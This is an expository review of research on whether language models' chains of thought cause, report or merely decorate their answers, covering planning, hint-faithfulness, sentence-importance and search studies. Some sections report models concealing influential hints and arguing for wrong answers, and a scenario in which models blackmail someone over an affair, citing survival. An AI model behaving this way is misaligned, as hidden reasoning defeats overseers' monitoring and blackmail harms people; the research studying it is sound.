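In principle, a model can carry out very long procedures by writing down each step. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested whether models of the time could learn to do this from examples. They used Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs, in which the solver must rearrange blocks into given stacks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given.

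GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 block-stacking problems when given no examples, while an ordinary planning program solves all of them. With examples that demonstrated the exact stacking procedure, GPT-4 solved 59.3%. With a much more general demonstration, which explained why each action was allowed and what state it led to, it solved only 6.9%. The examples used stacks of two or three blocks, and accuracy fell steeply as the test stacks grew towards twenty blocks, whichever examples the prompt included.

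Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns in the examples and hadn't learned the procedure. I find their evidence on stack height more convincing than their evidence on how specific the examples must be. The researchers tried an intermediate demonstration that works for any Blocksworld problem by taking every stack apart and rebuilding it. GPT-4 solved 51.3% of the simple stacking problems with it, not far below its result with the narrow version. Claude 3 Opus did better with the intermediate version (37.1%) than with the narrow one (24.5%).

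Small errors that add up over a long problem could explain the models' failures. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit. The model got all 118 possible one-step calculations right in isolation, but it still failed on longer expressions. This rules out mistakes in the calculations themselves, but the model could also have lost its place or copied the expression incorrectly, which testing each calculation separately wouldn't reveal. It did much better on coin flips, where examples of short sequences kept its accuracy above 90% up to about thirty flips.

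*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) describes similar failures in models that had seen worked planning examples. Their answers matched the style of the examples but were often wrong, and in Blocksworld the models had trouble tracking where the blocks were. Writing the order after each swap is supposed to make this kind of tracking easy, so models don't always benefit from the writing as much as they could.

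Stechly and colleagues tested only models released before the first reasoning models. There is reason to expect reinforcement learning to help, because it strengthens the steps a model wrote itself that led to right answers, while a worked example only shows the model what a solution looks like. Reasoning models also don't need examples in the prompt, so they can't depend on how closely those examples match the problem. If Bubeck is right that the unit distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought, such models can write useful steps for a problem that had no known solution to imitate.

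But a proof like that may not require repeating a single procedure hundreds of times, and the older models failed at that kind of repetition. The theorems also apply to reasoning models, which have the same forward pass, but they guarantee no more about these models than about the older ones. We still need to test trained models on block-stacking problems to find out whether they can stack twenty blocks, or two hundred.

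### Work done by the text

The written reasoning helps the model reach the answer, since accuracy rose when the reasoning came before the answer but not when it came after, and most of the gain disappeared when dots replaced the words. But the model may not reach the answer in the way the text describes. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led LaMDA, another Google model, to the right answer, and the reasoning was correct in all but two. Yet Claude's account of carrying the one was also a valid way to add 36 and 59, and it wasn't what the network had done. The experiments with dots also raise the possibility that a model uses the positions of ordinary words for calculations unrelated to their meaning.

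A model is more likely to depend on the steps it writes out when the problem is harder. It may work out the right order after four swaps in a single pass, without using the intermediate orders it writes down. But a model that gives the right order after a million swaps almost certainly couldn't have done so without the text, and the simplest explanation is that it used the orders it wrote down.

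## Whether the written steps produce the answer

A model that tracks a million swaps has to use the orders it writes down. Most chains of thought are less clear-cut, and someone who says a model reasons in its text could be making any of three claims. The claim about influence is that a different text would have led to a different answer. The claim about faithfulness is that the text reports what determined the answer. The claim about meaning is that the model uses the words as a reader would, so that after "carry the one" it adds one to the next column.

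Written steps can have their ordinary meaning, influence the answer, or faithfully report the model's reasoning, and one of these can be true without another. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 has its ordinary meaning, since it describes the school method correctly and a child could learn from it. But the model gave this account after the answer, so the account can't have influenced the answer. It was also unfaithful, because the circuits that Lindsey and colleagues traced never carried a one. Rows of dots can influence an answer without meaning or reporting anything. If a model writes "I remember this one" before naming the capital of France, the remark may be true, but deleting it wouldn't change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled may still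 be accurate. A model could also report its reasoning faithfully in a private code, using words that had lost their ordinary meaning.

### Hidden hints

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues devised what is now the standard test of faithfulness. Before a question, they put worked examples that pushed the model towards a particular answer, for instance by making (A) the right answer every time. The model then chose that answer more often, but its chains of thought gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern.

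In 2025 Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mention hints that influence their answers. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours (A), or fake metadata containing the answer. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. On average, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. For a group of more troubling hints, including a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%.

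The unfaithful texts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving the hint out to save space. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded Claude for picking wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to pick them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios it mentioned the hint in under 2% of its texts. Instead, it often argued for the wrong answer.

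These percentages cover only cases in which a model used a planted hint, so they don't estimate how often chains of thought are unfaithful in general. The R1 figure is also uncertain because it depends heavily on which model judges whether a text mentions the hint. Anthropic also concedes that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought.

An unmentioned hint might change only the model's final answer, after the model has worked through the question as usual, or it might change the written reasoning itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this on a 14-billion-weight model trained on R1's output. They found 40 questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning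 the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of that chain of thought, and had the model finish the rest 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the text was pasted in. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. So the hint worked through the text, by slightly biasing many choices about what to recall and whether to reconsider. Hinted models wrote "Wait" 30% less often. These texts influenced the answer, but they didn't reveal that there had been a hint.

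### Cutting and corrupting the text

Lanham and colleagues tested more directly whether the written steps influence the answer, by changing what a model had written. In one multiple-choice question, 30% of Huhulians, an invented people, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model, which had 175 billion weights, correctly multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's text and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the right figure, but the model used the altered one in its own text, as a reader would.

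The effect varied across the eight sets of questions. On three sets of school science questions, writing a chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. It also raised accuracy most on AQuA, from 28% to 43%. A large influence on the answer didn't always bring a large gain in accuracy, though. The second-largest influence was on a set of logic questions, where accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%.

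To check whether the exact wording carried hidden information, the researchers had another model reword the beginning of each text without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed, so it probably didn't. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion weights more often changed its answer after writing than the larger model did, presumably because the larger model already had the answer in more cases.

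How much a model's answer depends on its written steps varies with its training as well as its size. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that, on commonsense and analytical questions, models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model's output relied heavily on their written steps, while ordinary chat models and other reasoning models often wrote steps to fit an answer they already had. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2025) reports that worked examples in the prompt strengthen the causal link from reasoning to answer, whereas later rounds of training on human feedback weaken it.

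### Replacing one sentence at a time

Cutting a model's reasoning short and forcing an answer can miss the sentence that mattered most. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, for a total of 20. That is one too many, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model started converting the number to decimal instead, which led to 419,430 and eventually to the right answer, 19. Forcing an answer straight after that sentence makes it look unimportant, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

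Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model finish 100 times from just after a sentence $S$ and 100 times from just before it, keeping only those runs in the second group where the new sentence meant something different. They then compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of runs ending in answer $a$ when the model wrote a different sentence, and $q(a)$ is the share when it kept $S$. The importance is zero if the two shares are equal for every answer. Suppose a model answers 19 in 80% of runs with the sentence and 30% of runs without it, and answers 20 in the rest. The importance is then $0.3\log(0.3/0.8)+0.7\log(0.7/0.2)$, or about 0.58.

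Across 20 chains of thought for ten hard maths problems, the most important sentences tended to be those that set out a plan or went back on an earlier step. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less by this measure. The calculations are still needed, but once the model has decided to convert to decimal, for example, it will do the arithmetic in nearly every run, so replacing one line of it changes little.

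If two sets of runs from a language model differ in just one sentence, any systematic difference in what follows comes from that sentence, because the model carries its reasoning forward only through the text. By contrast, when a person says "wait", they may already have changed their mind, and the word may have no effect of its own.

Macar and colleagues used the same method in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone by threatening to expose an affair. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns changed the rate of blackmail relatively little. The effects were much larger when the researchers reran the model until it produced such a sentence itself and then let it continue, and in some cases this eliminated blackmail. The handwritten sentences fitted badly with the rest of the text, and the model often ignored or quickly overrode them. Experiments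 that insert mistakes, like the one about the Huhulians, may therefore underestimate how much a model depends on what it writes.

Some of the models' stated reasons made almost no difference to their decisions. When the researchers kept thoughts such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" out of the whole text, four models decided to blackmail about as often as before, even though such thoughts look like the motive. Removing sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

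### Writing on after the answer is settled

A chain of thought is performative if the model keeps writing out deliberation after it has internally settled on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for performative reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and in GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They tested the models on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond contains 198 science questions that require graduate-level expertise.

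At many points in each text, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, in three ways. First, they used a probe that learns which of the tokens so far to give the most weight, because ordinary probes, which read the activity at a single token, did little better than guessing. Second, they stopped the model and forced it to answer. Third, they gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which named the answer the first model had committed to in the text, if any.

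On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, well before the reader was. On the hard ones, all three started near chance, and their accuracy generally rose together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during a response, and called the average difference between the two slopes the performativity rate. They also calculated this rate with forced answers in place of the probe.

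| Model and questions | Probe and reader | Forced answers and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate compares slopes, so a value of 0.417 means that the reader was catching up with a probe that had little left to gain. It doesn't mean that 41.7% of the text is performative. A model whose internal answer stayed a constant distance ahead of its text would score zero. The rate also differs much more between easy and hard questions for R1 than for GPT-OSS, which still scored 0.227 on the hard ones.

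The forced answers show that the network both contained the answer early on and could already have given it. For example, when R1 was asked about the term "New World Order", the probe put the probability of its eventual answer above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. Some writing of this kind could be useful checking. But stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% saved 68% of the tokens on the easier questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. On the hard questions, stopping at 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy, so even there much of the text came after R1 could have answered almost as accurately.

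Boppana and colleagues also asked whether written reversals, such as "wait" or a sudden realisation, reflect real changes of mind. In one example, R1 had to say what a line of code prints in Python 3. At first it leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's estimate for that option reached 90%. When R1 then wrote about the difference between the two versions, the probe's prediction switched too, so in this case the written change of mind accompanied a real one.

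That pattern generally holds, but less strictly than it should according to the paper's abstract, where reversals occur "almost exclusively" alongside large internal shifts. In responses where the probe started above 90% and stayed there, 2.0% of the steps were reversals, compared with 4.5% in the rest. So reversals are about twice as common when the model is internally less certain, but some appear when nothing inside seems to be changing. Their timing is even less regular. On the easier questions, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in writing within ten steps of an internal shift as at other times, but this didn't hold on the hard questions. In GPT-OSS, the written reversal tended to come before the internal shift.

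### The case against calling them thoughts

Subbarao Kambhampati, who suspects that models mostly retrieve approximate answers, thinks that words like "thought" and "reasoning trace" mislead people about the text a model writes before its answer. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) prefer "intermediate tokens". They accept that the tokens improve accuracy, but object to assuming that the tokens lead to the answer by steps a reader could follow and check. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so nothing requires the steps to be valid, and a model trained on many examples of people working through problems will write things like "aha" whether or not anything has happened inside it. They also report that showing people this text made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

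Their main evidence comes from mazes, where a program can check every step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through grids of 30 by 30 cells. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a search program called A* had solved it, and the path. A* repeatedly explores the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

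$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance travelled from the start and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left. The record lists each cell with these two numbers.

Models trained on these records found more correct paths than models trained on the paths alone, but they often wrote an invalid record before a correct path. The researchers then paired each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. Models trained on these swapped records did about as well as those trained on the correct records, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Kambhampati and colleagues think this suggests that models benefit from a consistent pattern, regardless of its meaning. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy without reliably making the records more valid.

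Kambhampati and colleagues propose that intermediate tokens may work like a learned addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some extra text $A$ such that

$$P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T+A) > P(\text{the model solves } T \text{ given } T)$$

and training may teach the model to produce it. Nothing in this inequality requires $A$ to make sense to anyone.

The maze experiment shows that a text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots. The researchers corrupted the training data, so the swapped records were always unrelated to the maze the model was solving, and training gave it no reason to use them as a search. A large language model has already learned from vast amounts of text in which "20% of 30%" leads to 6%. Lanham and colleagues corrupted such a model's written steps after training, and in the Huhulian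 example the model calculated with the new number.

But pretraining doesn't guarantee that the connection lasts. Kambhampati and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Qwen models on question-answering examples with wrong intermediate steps and right answers. These models did even better than ones trained with correct steps. So a model can start with words that have their ordinary meaning and still learn to benefit from false text.

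Hard problems provide the best reply to Kambhampati and colleagues, because a model that can't reach the answer in a single pass has to rely on the text it writes. The near-zero rate for R1 on hard questions fits this, as does the list of swaps. If a model needs the text, that is good evidence that the text influences the answer. It's also some evidence that the words have their ordinary meaning, because the easiest way for a pretrained model to store a number is to write the number. It's much weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a model could need every line of a calculation and still leave out the hint that made it choose that calculation. Anthropic found that models tended to mention hints less often on harder questions, perhaps because a model is more likely to use a hint when the answer isn't obvious.

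In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine open-weight models on seven sets of problems. After each step, they read the probability of the correct answer from the network's activity and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The internal signal and the text agreed on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the model had already settled on an answer internally but was still writing. Replacing the text of those steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighbouring steps lowered it more.

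Li and colleagues found that agreement tended to be lower where writing helped more, with a correlation of −0.42 between agreement and the gain from writing. One would expect the opposite if hard problems made chains of thought more faithful. However, much of this correlation comes from one set of planning problems, ProsQA, and a rank correlation wasn't significant. Low agreement also doesn't mean that all of the text is unnecessary. A model that settles on its answer at step two of ten may have needed step one to get there, and its text counts as disagreeing until it states the answer. Still, even when a problem is hard enough to require some writing, the model may not need all of it.

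Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that intermediate tokens can have interpretable meaning but don't have to, and the evidence supports that. They also suggest that any match between the words and the computation may be a coincidence inherited from training text. But the Huhulian sum and the conversion to decimal are hard to explain that way, because in both cases the model then used what it had written as a reader would. They also argue that "aha" can't mark a sudden change in the model's internal state, because the next pass differs only by that one token. But the Python example shows that the network's internal answer can change as the text grows.

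### Confabulation in models and people

Claude's account of carrying the one resembles the explanations people gave Nisbett and Wilson for their choices. In both cases, the explanation was a standard one that an onlooker could have supplied, and it was apparently given as a description of what had happened. A model that uses a hint but leaves it out of its written steps is also a little like a shopper who denies that the position of the stockings affected their choice.

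The causes may only partly overlap. Claude may have drawn on descriptions of addition in its training text, much as the shoppers drew on general ideas about why people choose things. But reasoning models also have a training history that people lack. Boppana and colleagues point out that rewarding right answers tends to keep the written steps relevant and mostly true, because irrelevant or false steps often lead to wrong answers. It does little to keep the steps brief or make the model disclose its answer early. A model trained this way could write three unnecessary rounds of options simply because nothing discouraged it.

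A chain of thought also comes before the answer, while the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, so it's closer to thinking aloud in that respect. But people who think aloud would probably have had much the same thoughts in silence, whereas a model's text becomes part of the input for everything it writes next. An invented reason can therefore affect the answer, even if it began as an imitation of how people explain themselves.

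Macar and colleagues gave a model reasoning that it had written under the influence of a hint, but left out the hint itself. The model continued from that reasoning, much as participants in choice blindness experiments defended a photograph they hadn't chosen. Those participants could in principle have remembered the face they picked, whereas the model could compare the pasted sentences only with the question and its general knowledge.

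## Whether a chain of thought is a search

A chain of thought in which the model tries one approach, rejects it and tries another resembles a planner's search tree written out in sentences. It counts as a search only if the model works out in the text where the candidate steps lead, and the results affect which step it takes. The surest way to meet both conditions is to have an ordinary program run the search and call the language model for help.

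### Searches run by an outside program

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) built such a program around GPT-4 in *Tree of Thoughts* and tested it on the Game of 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the program prompts GPT-4 to propose first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then prompts GPT-4 three times per proposal to judge whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, with the options "sure", "maybe" and "impossible". The program keeps the five best candidates, prompts GPT-4 for next steps from each, and repeats this until one number is left.

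On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with a chain of thought and 74% with this program. About 60% of the chains of thought had already failed after the first step, such as "4 + 9", but the model carried on from there. More than half of the gain came from judging steps before taking them, since the program still solved 45% when it kept only one candidate at a time. Even when GPT-4 wrote 100 separate chains of thought for each game, at least one was right in only 49% of games.

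Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, gave the language model a second job, as the world model. In Blocksworld, one prompt has the model choose among moves such as picking up the orange block, and another has the same model describe how the blocks will stand afterwards. The program runs a tree search of the same family as MuZero's. It scores each move by $r_1$, which reflects how likely the model was to make that move, and $r_2$, which reflects how many of the goal's conditions the predicted state meets. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of such systems, gives the combined reward as

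$$r = r_1^{\alpha}\, r_2^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the model's instinct and progress towards the goal. The program backs these rewards up the tree. With it, LLaMA-33B solved an average of 64% of problems that take two, four or six steps, while chain-of-thought prompting failed on almost all of them.

This system passes all four tests for planning, but only through the combined work of a program and a language model. The program lists the legal moves, stores the search tree and passes scores back up it, while the language model supplies the predictions and some of the scores.

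Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, measured how much an outside search adds to a model that already plays well. They trained a transformer with 2.7 billion weights only on text about chess and three other board games, until it could predict the legal moves, the next position and the chance of winning after each move. Choosing the move with the best predicted chance gave it an estimated chess rating of 2923. The rating rose to 2988 when a program ran 100 simulations per move, using the model's predictions instead of a chess engine, and to 3209 with 2,000 simulations.

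There is little to argue about in these cases, because the builders put the planning into the program. It is still unclear what a model does on its own.

### Acting to find out

A program built around a model doesn't have to search through alternatives. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had Google's PaLM write a thought, take an action such as looking up a Wikipedia page, read the result, and write another thought. The thoughts change only the text the model sees next, while the actions bring in outside information.

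On a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, ReAct got 60.9% right, compared with 56.3% for a chain of thought alone. On questions that combine facts from several articles, it did slightly worse, with 27.4% against 29.4%. In a sample of wrong answers that the researchers labelled by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with a chain of thought and none of those with ReAct. ReAct's failures more often came from reasoning errors, such as repeating the same thought and action.

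A model using ReAct learns what an action does by taking it, whereas a planner predicts the result first. Learning by acting works for finding a pepper shaker in a simulated kitchen, where a model that opens the wrong cabinet can open the next one, but not for chess, where a player can't take a move back. The model's written thoughts may include a plan, but ReAct doesn't require it to compare outcomes, so a policy that chooses each step without such comparisons could produce both the thoughts and the actions.

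*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) casts doubt even on the benefit of alternating thoughts with actions. In the same simulated household, models did well mainly because the worked examples in the prompt closely resembled the task, and changes as small as using synonyms in the examples could lower their performance.

### Training on written searches

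Most of the text that language models learn from contains finished solutions without the dead ends. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is also trained on the dead ends. They used Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. To make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, for example, one can add 74 and 24 to get 98, add 36 and 44 to get 80, and subtract 80 from 98. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows four operations, so there are 24 possible first steps, then 12 second steps and 4 last steps, or 1,152 sequences.

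The researchers trained two small transformers from scratch on the same 500,000 problems. The training data for one contained only the steps of a correct solution to each problem. The data for the other contained records of searches by simple programs that used 12 strategies, and 43% of these searches never found a solution. The model trained on searches solved 51.3% of new problems, and the model trained on solutions solved 25.7%.

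In the maze experiments, transformers learned just as well from the record of a search through the wrong maze, which suggests caution in treating a chain of thought as a search. But the Countdown model's searches were mostly valid. Its error rate in exploring states was 0.8%, although it made about two arithmetic mistakes per problem. The researchers counted a problem as solved only if a correct sequence of steps appeared in the text.

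Further training that rewarded correct answers improved the model, which then solved about 36% of a set of problems that the original searches had failed on. The original data recorded only one search per problem, though, so a different strategy might have solved them. On problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve, the model succeeded only about 4% of the time.

Writing out a search isn't always the best use of computation. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025) compared models that backtrack in one long text with models that make many separate attempts, given the same amount of computation. Backtracking did worse on Countdown and better on Sudoku. Their explanations include that training on fixed search records can lock a model into a poor strategy, and that making a model write every step can make it less likely to work things out internally.

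A search in Countdown can stop when it reaches the target, but a search in chess also needs backup, which means using the ratings of later positions to rate the current moves. Schultz and colleagues trained their board-game model to do this in text. The prompt sets how many moves to consider and how far ahead to look. The model then writes out the positions, rates them, and works back up the tree by the minimax rule, with no outside program. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better when the prompt specified a bigger tree. In one position, its initial estimates favoured a move to d6, but after following its three best moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

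So a transformer can carry out a search, including the backup, in its own text. But both of these models learned to do this from other programs' search records, and neither could hold a conversation. Developers of reasoning models mostly reward right answers and let the model work out how to reach them.

### Checking and backtracking

Reasoning models pick up some of these habits. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) describes them as doing "in-context search", meaning they make several attempts within one text and can still read the failed ones. This behaviour emerges during reinforcement learning, but not in every model.

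Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, investigated why. They trained two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with identical reinforcement learning. Both started out poor at it, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Even before this training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows some of the time.

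To test this explanation, the researchers first trained Llama on examples that included backtracking, and it then improved about as much as Qwen. Examples that all ended in wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the right habits. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless tokens left Llama at 30 to 35%, so the habits help beyond the effect of extra tokens.

In Countdown, this kind of trial and error is a search. The model writes down what each combination makes, compares it with the target, and answers with one that matches. Given a new target, it finds a different answer without retraining. Late in training, Qwen often stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another, so a chain of thought can still be a search after it stops sounding deliberative.

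Models vary a lot in how much they search, even when they give the same answer. In *ReJump*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned chains of thought into trees and labelled each move as calculating, checking or backtracking. Asked to make 24 from 3, 11, 11 and 12, three models all found (3 − 11/11) × 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it directly, Grok 3 Mini did the same and then checked the result, and DeepSeek-R1 explored several other paths. Across the problems they studied, reasoning models did better than prompted ones by producing a greater variety of solutions, though their individual attempts were not necessarily more accurate.

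Once a reasoning model has an answer, it seldom changes it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 responses to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked each point where the model reached a possible answer. Over 90% of later answers repeated the previous one, and usually under 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17 to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, which fits the evidence that chains of thought on easy questions are often performative.

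That is little gain for the effort, but the models may still search often, because Kang and colleagues counted only what came after a complete answer. A model that drops three approaches before its first answer has backtracked three times, and their figures would include none of this.

Some backtracking may not show up in text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that runs the same four layers repeatedly and answers multiple-choice questions without writing any steps. In 32% of cases, it first favoured one answer and then abandoned it. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The model revised its answer in these cases, but shifting probability between options is not the same as working out what an action would lead to.

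### Losing track of the tree

A search program keeps a list of what it has tried, but a language model has to find this information in its own text, and often doesn't. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet trying to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. It tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 repeatedly before finding 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). On the same problem, QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, alternated between two failed ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

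Lu and colleagues call an exploration systematic if every step is legal, it reaches a solution, and it includes no step that neither leads to a solution nor rules something out. They also worked out what happens to a model that sometimes overlooks a branch. Suppose that a problem takes $d$ two-way decisions and has $m$ solutions, and that at each decision the model keeps the branch it needs with probability $q$. Its chance of finding a solution is then

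$$p = 1-(1-q^{\,d-1})^m$$

With $q = 0.9$ and ten solutions, the model is almost certain to succeed at a depth of 5. At a depth of 20 its chance is 77%, and at 40 it is 15%. A model could therefore do very well on a test of short problems and fail on longer ones of the same type.

To see whether real models behave like this, the researchers asked six of them, including OpenAI's o3, to list every distinct ordering of a set of items with some duplicates. As the number of orderings rose, all six missed a larger share of them, and the smaller models declined faster. The models had to write their reasoning in a prescribed format, which may have made the task harder, and newer models may handle more orderings before they decline.

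This is evidence that the models search badly, not that they don't search. MuZero also leaves nearly all of the chess tree unexplored, but it chooses which branches to skip, using its visit counts to decide where to look next. When Claude tries the same sum again, it has failed to keep track of what it already tried.

### Search trees from four-in-a-row

A model can also write out a good search and then choose its move on other grounds. Chen and colleagues looked for this in four-in-a-row, the game that van Opheusden and colleagues used to study people. They entered 27 models in a tournament, counting different effort settings of the same model separately, and had every pair play four games. They had full chains of thought for 14 of the 27, a total of 9,696 texts, one for each turn.

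GPT-5 converted each text into a search tree. For example, suppose a model wrote about one possible move, two replies the opponent could make to it, and then a different first move. The tree would have two first moves, with two replies under the first. To check the conversion, a person also made trees for 140 texts. These were identical to GPT-5's in 75% of cases, and most of the mismatches were small.

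Models that wrote bigger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also won more at high effort than at medium effort, with the same weights. But the trees were shallow. The deepest line in a text averaged 1.78 plies across the models (1.00 to 3.48 for individual models), compared with an estimated 4 to 6 plies for people. When the researchers used both breadth (the number of first moves considered) and depth to predict how often a model won, only breadth mattered.

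They then asked which rule best predicts each model's move. Every rule scores a position by counting patterns, as in the study of people, and by how central the pieces are. The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the tree's lines and backs the scores up by minimax. The myopic rule scores only the position straight after each first move. A mixed rule gives the later positions a weight, like $g$ in the earlier example with moves A and B. The last rule doesn't use the tree and covers every legal move.

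The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable data. On turns where exactly one of the two was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. In the mixed rule, the best weight for later positions was close to zero for every model. The myopic rule also beat the rule that ignored the trees, so the trees did contain useful information, but most of it was in which first moves the model had considered.

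A pruning experiment on three of the models tested whether the chain of thought caused the choice of move. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by the first move it discussed and the plies it mentioned. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs, gave the model its edited text, and had it choose a move immediately. Deleting only the paragraphs that announced the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. The table shows the effect of deleting more.

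| Deleted along with the final decision | Moves changed, model 1 (%) | Model 2 (%) | Model 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the chosen move | 32.0 | 38.8 | 60.2 |
| Everything about the most discussed other move | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Everything about the chosen move except first-ply paragraphs | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| The same, but also keeping second-ply paragraphs | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Restoring the first-ply paragraphs left almost nothing for the deeper ones to explain. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models "generate deep lookahead but fail to act on it".

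### How far the conclusion holds

The pruning experiment supports this less firmly than it appears from the table. The restored paragraphs are those that mention no later moves, but they can include verdicts. Suppose a model follows a move for three plies, finds that the opponent can't stop it, and then writes in a new paragraph that the move looks strong. That paragraph names only the first move, so it would be restored, along with the result of the deep search. Removing the search could then leave the model's answer unchanged even if the answer depended on it. A better test would change a deep line, for instance by adding a reply that wins for the opponent, and let the model continue from there.

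The comparison of rules doesn't have this weakness. If the verdicts reflected deep search, the full-tree rule should have predicted the moves better than it did. But that rule treats the written tree as complete. If a model mentions only one weak reply, that reply counts as the opponent's best. Chen and colleagues accept that models may follow rules other than minimax, and such a rule might still use what a model found on a deep line. They showed that their method can usually tell myopic choices from full-tree ones in simulated data, but that doesn't help if the models follow a third rule.

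The myopic rule is also less short-sighted than its name suggests. If a move leaves the opponent with three in a line and room for a fourth, the pattern count can penalise it heavily, much as a search one ply deeper would. When the researchers replaced the patterns with a more general set of counts, the myopic rule still beat the full-tree rule for every model, but three of the 13 models now gave some weight to later positions. The highest weight was 0.44, for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, enough to switch the choice from A to B in the earlier example. But the shallow programs that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to people could use similar patterns, and the programs with a tree search still predicted people's moves better.

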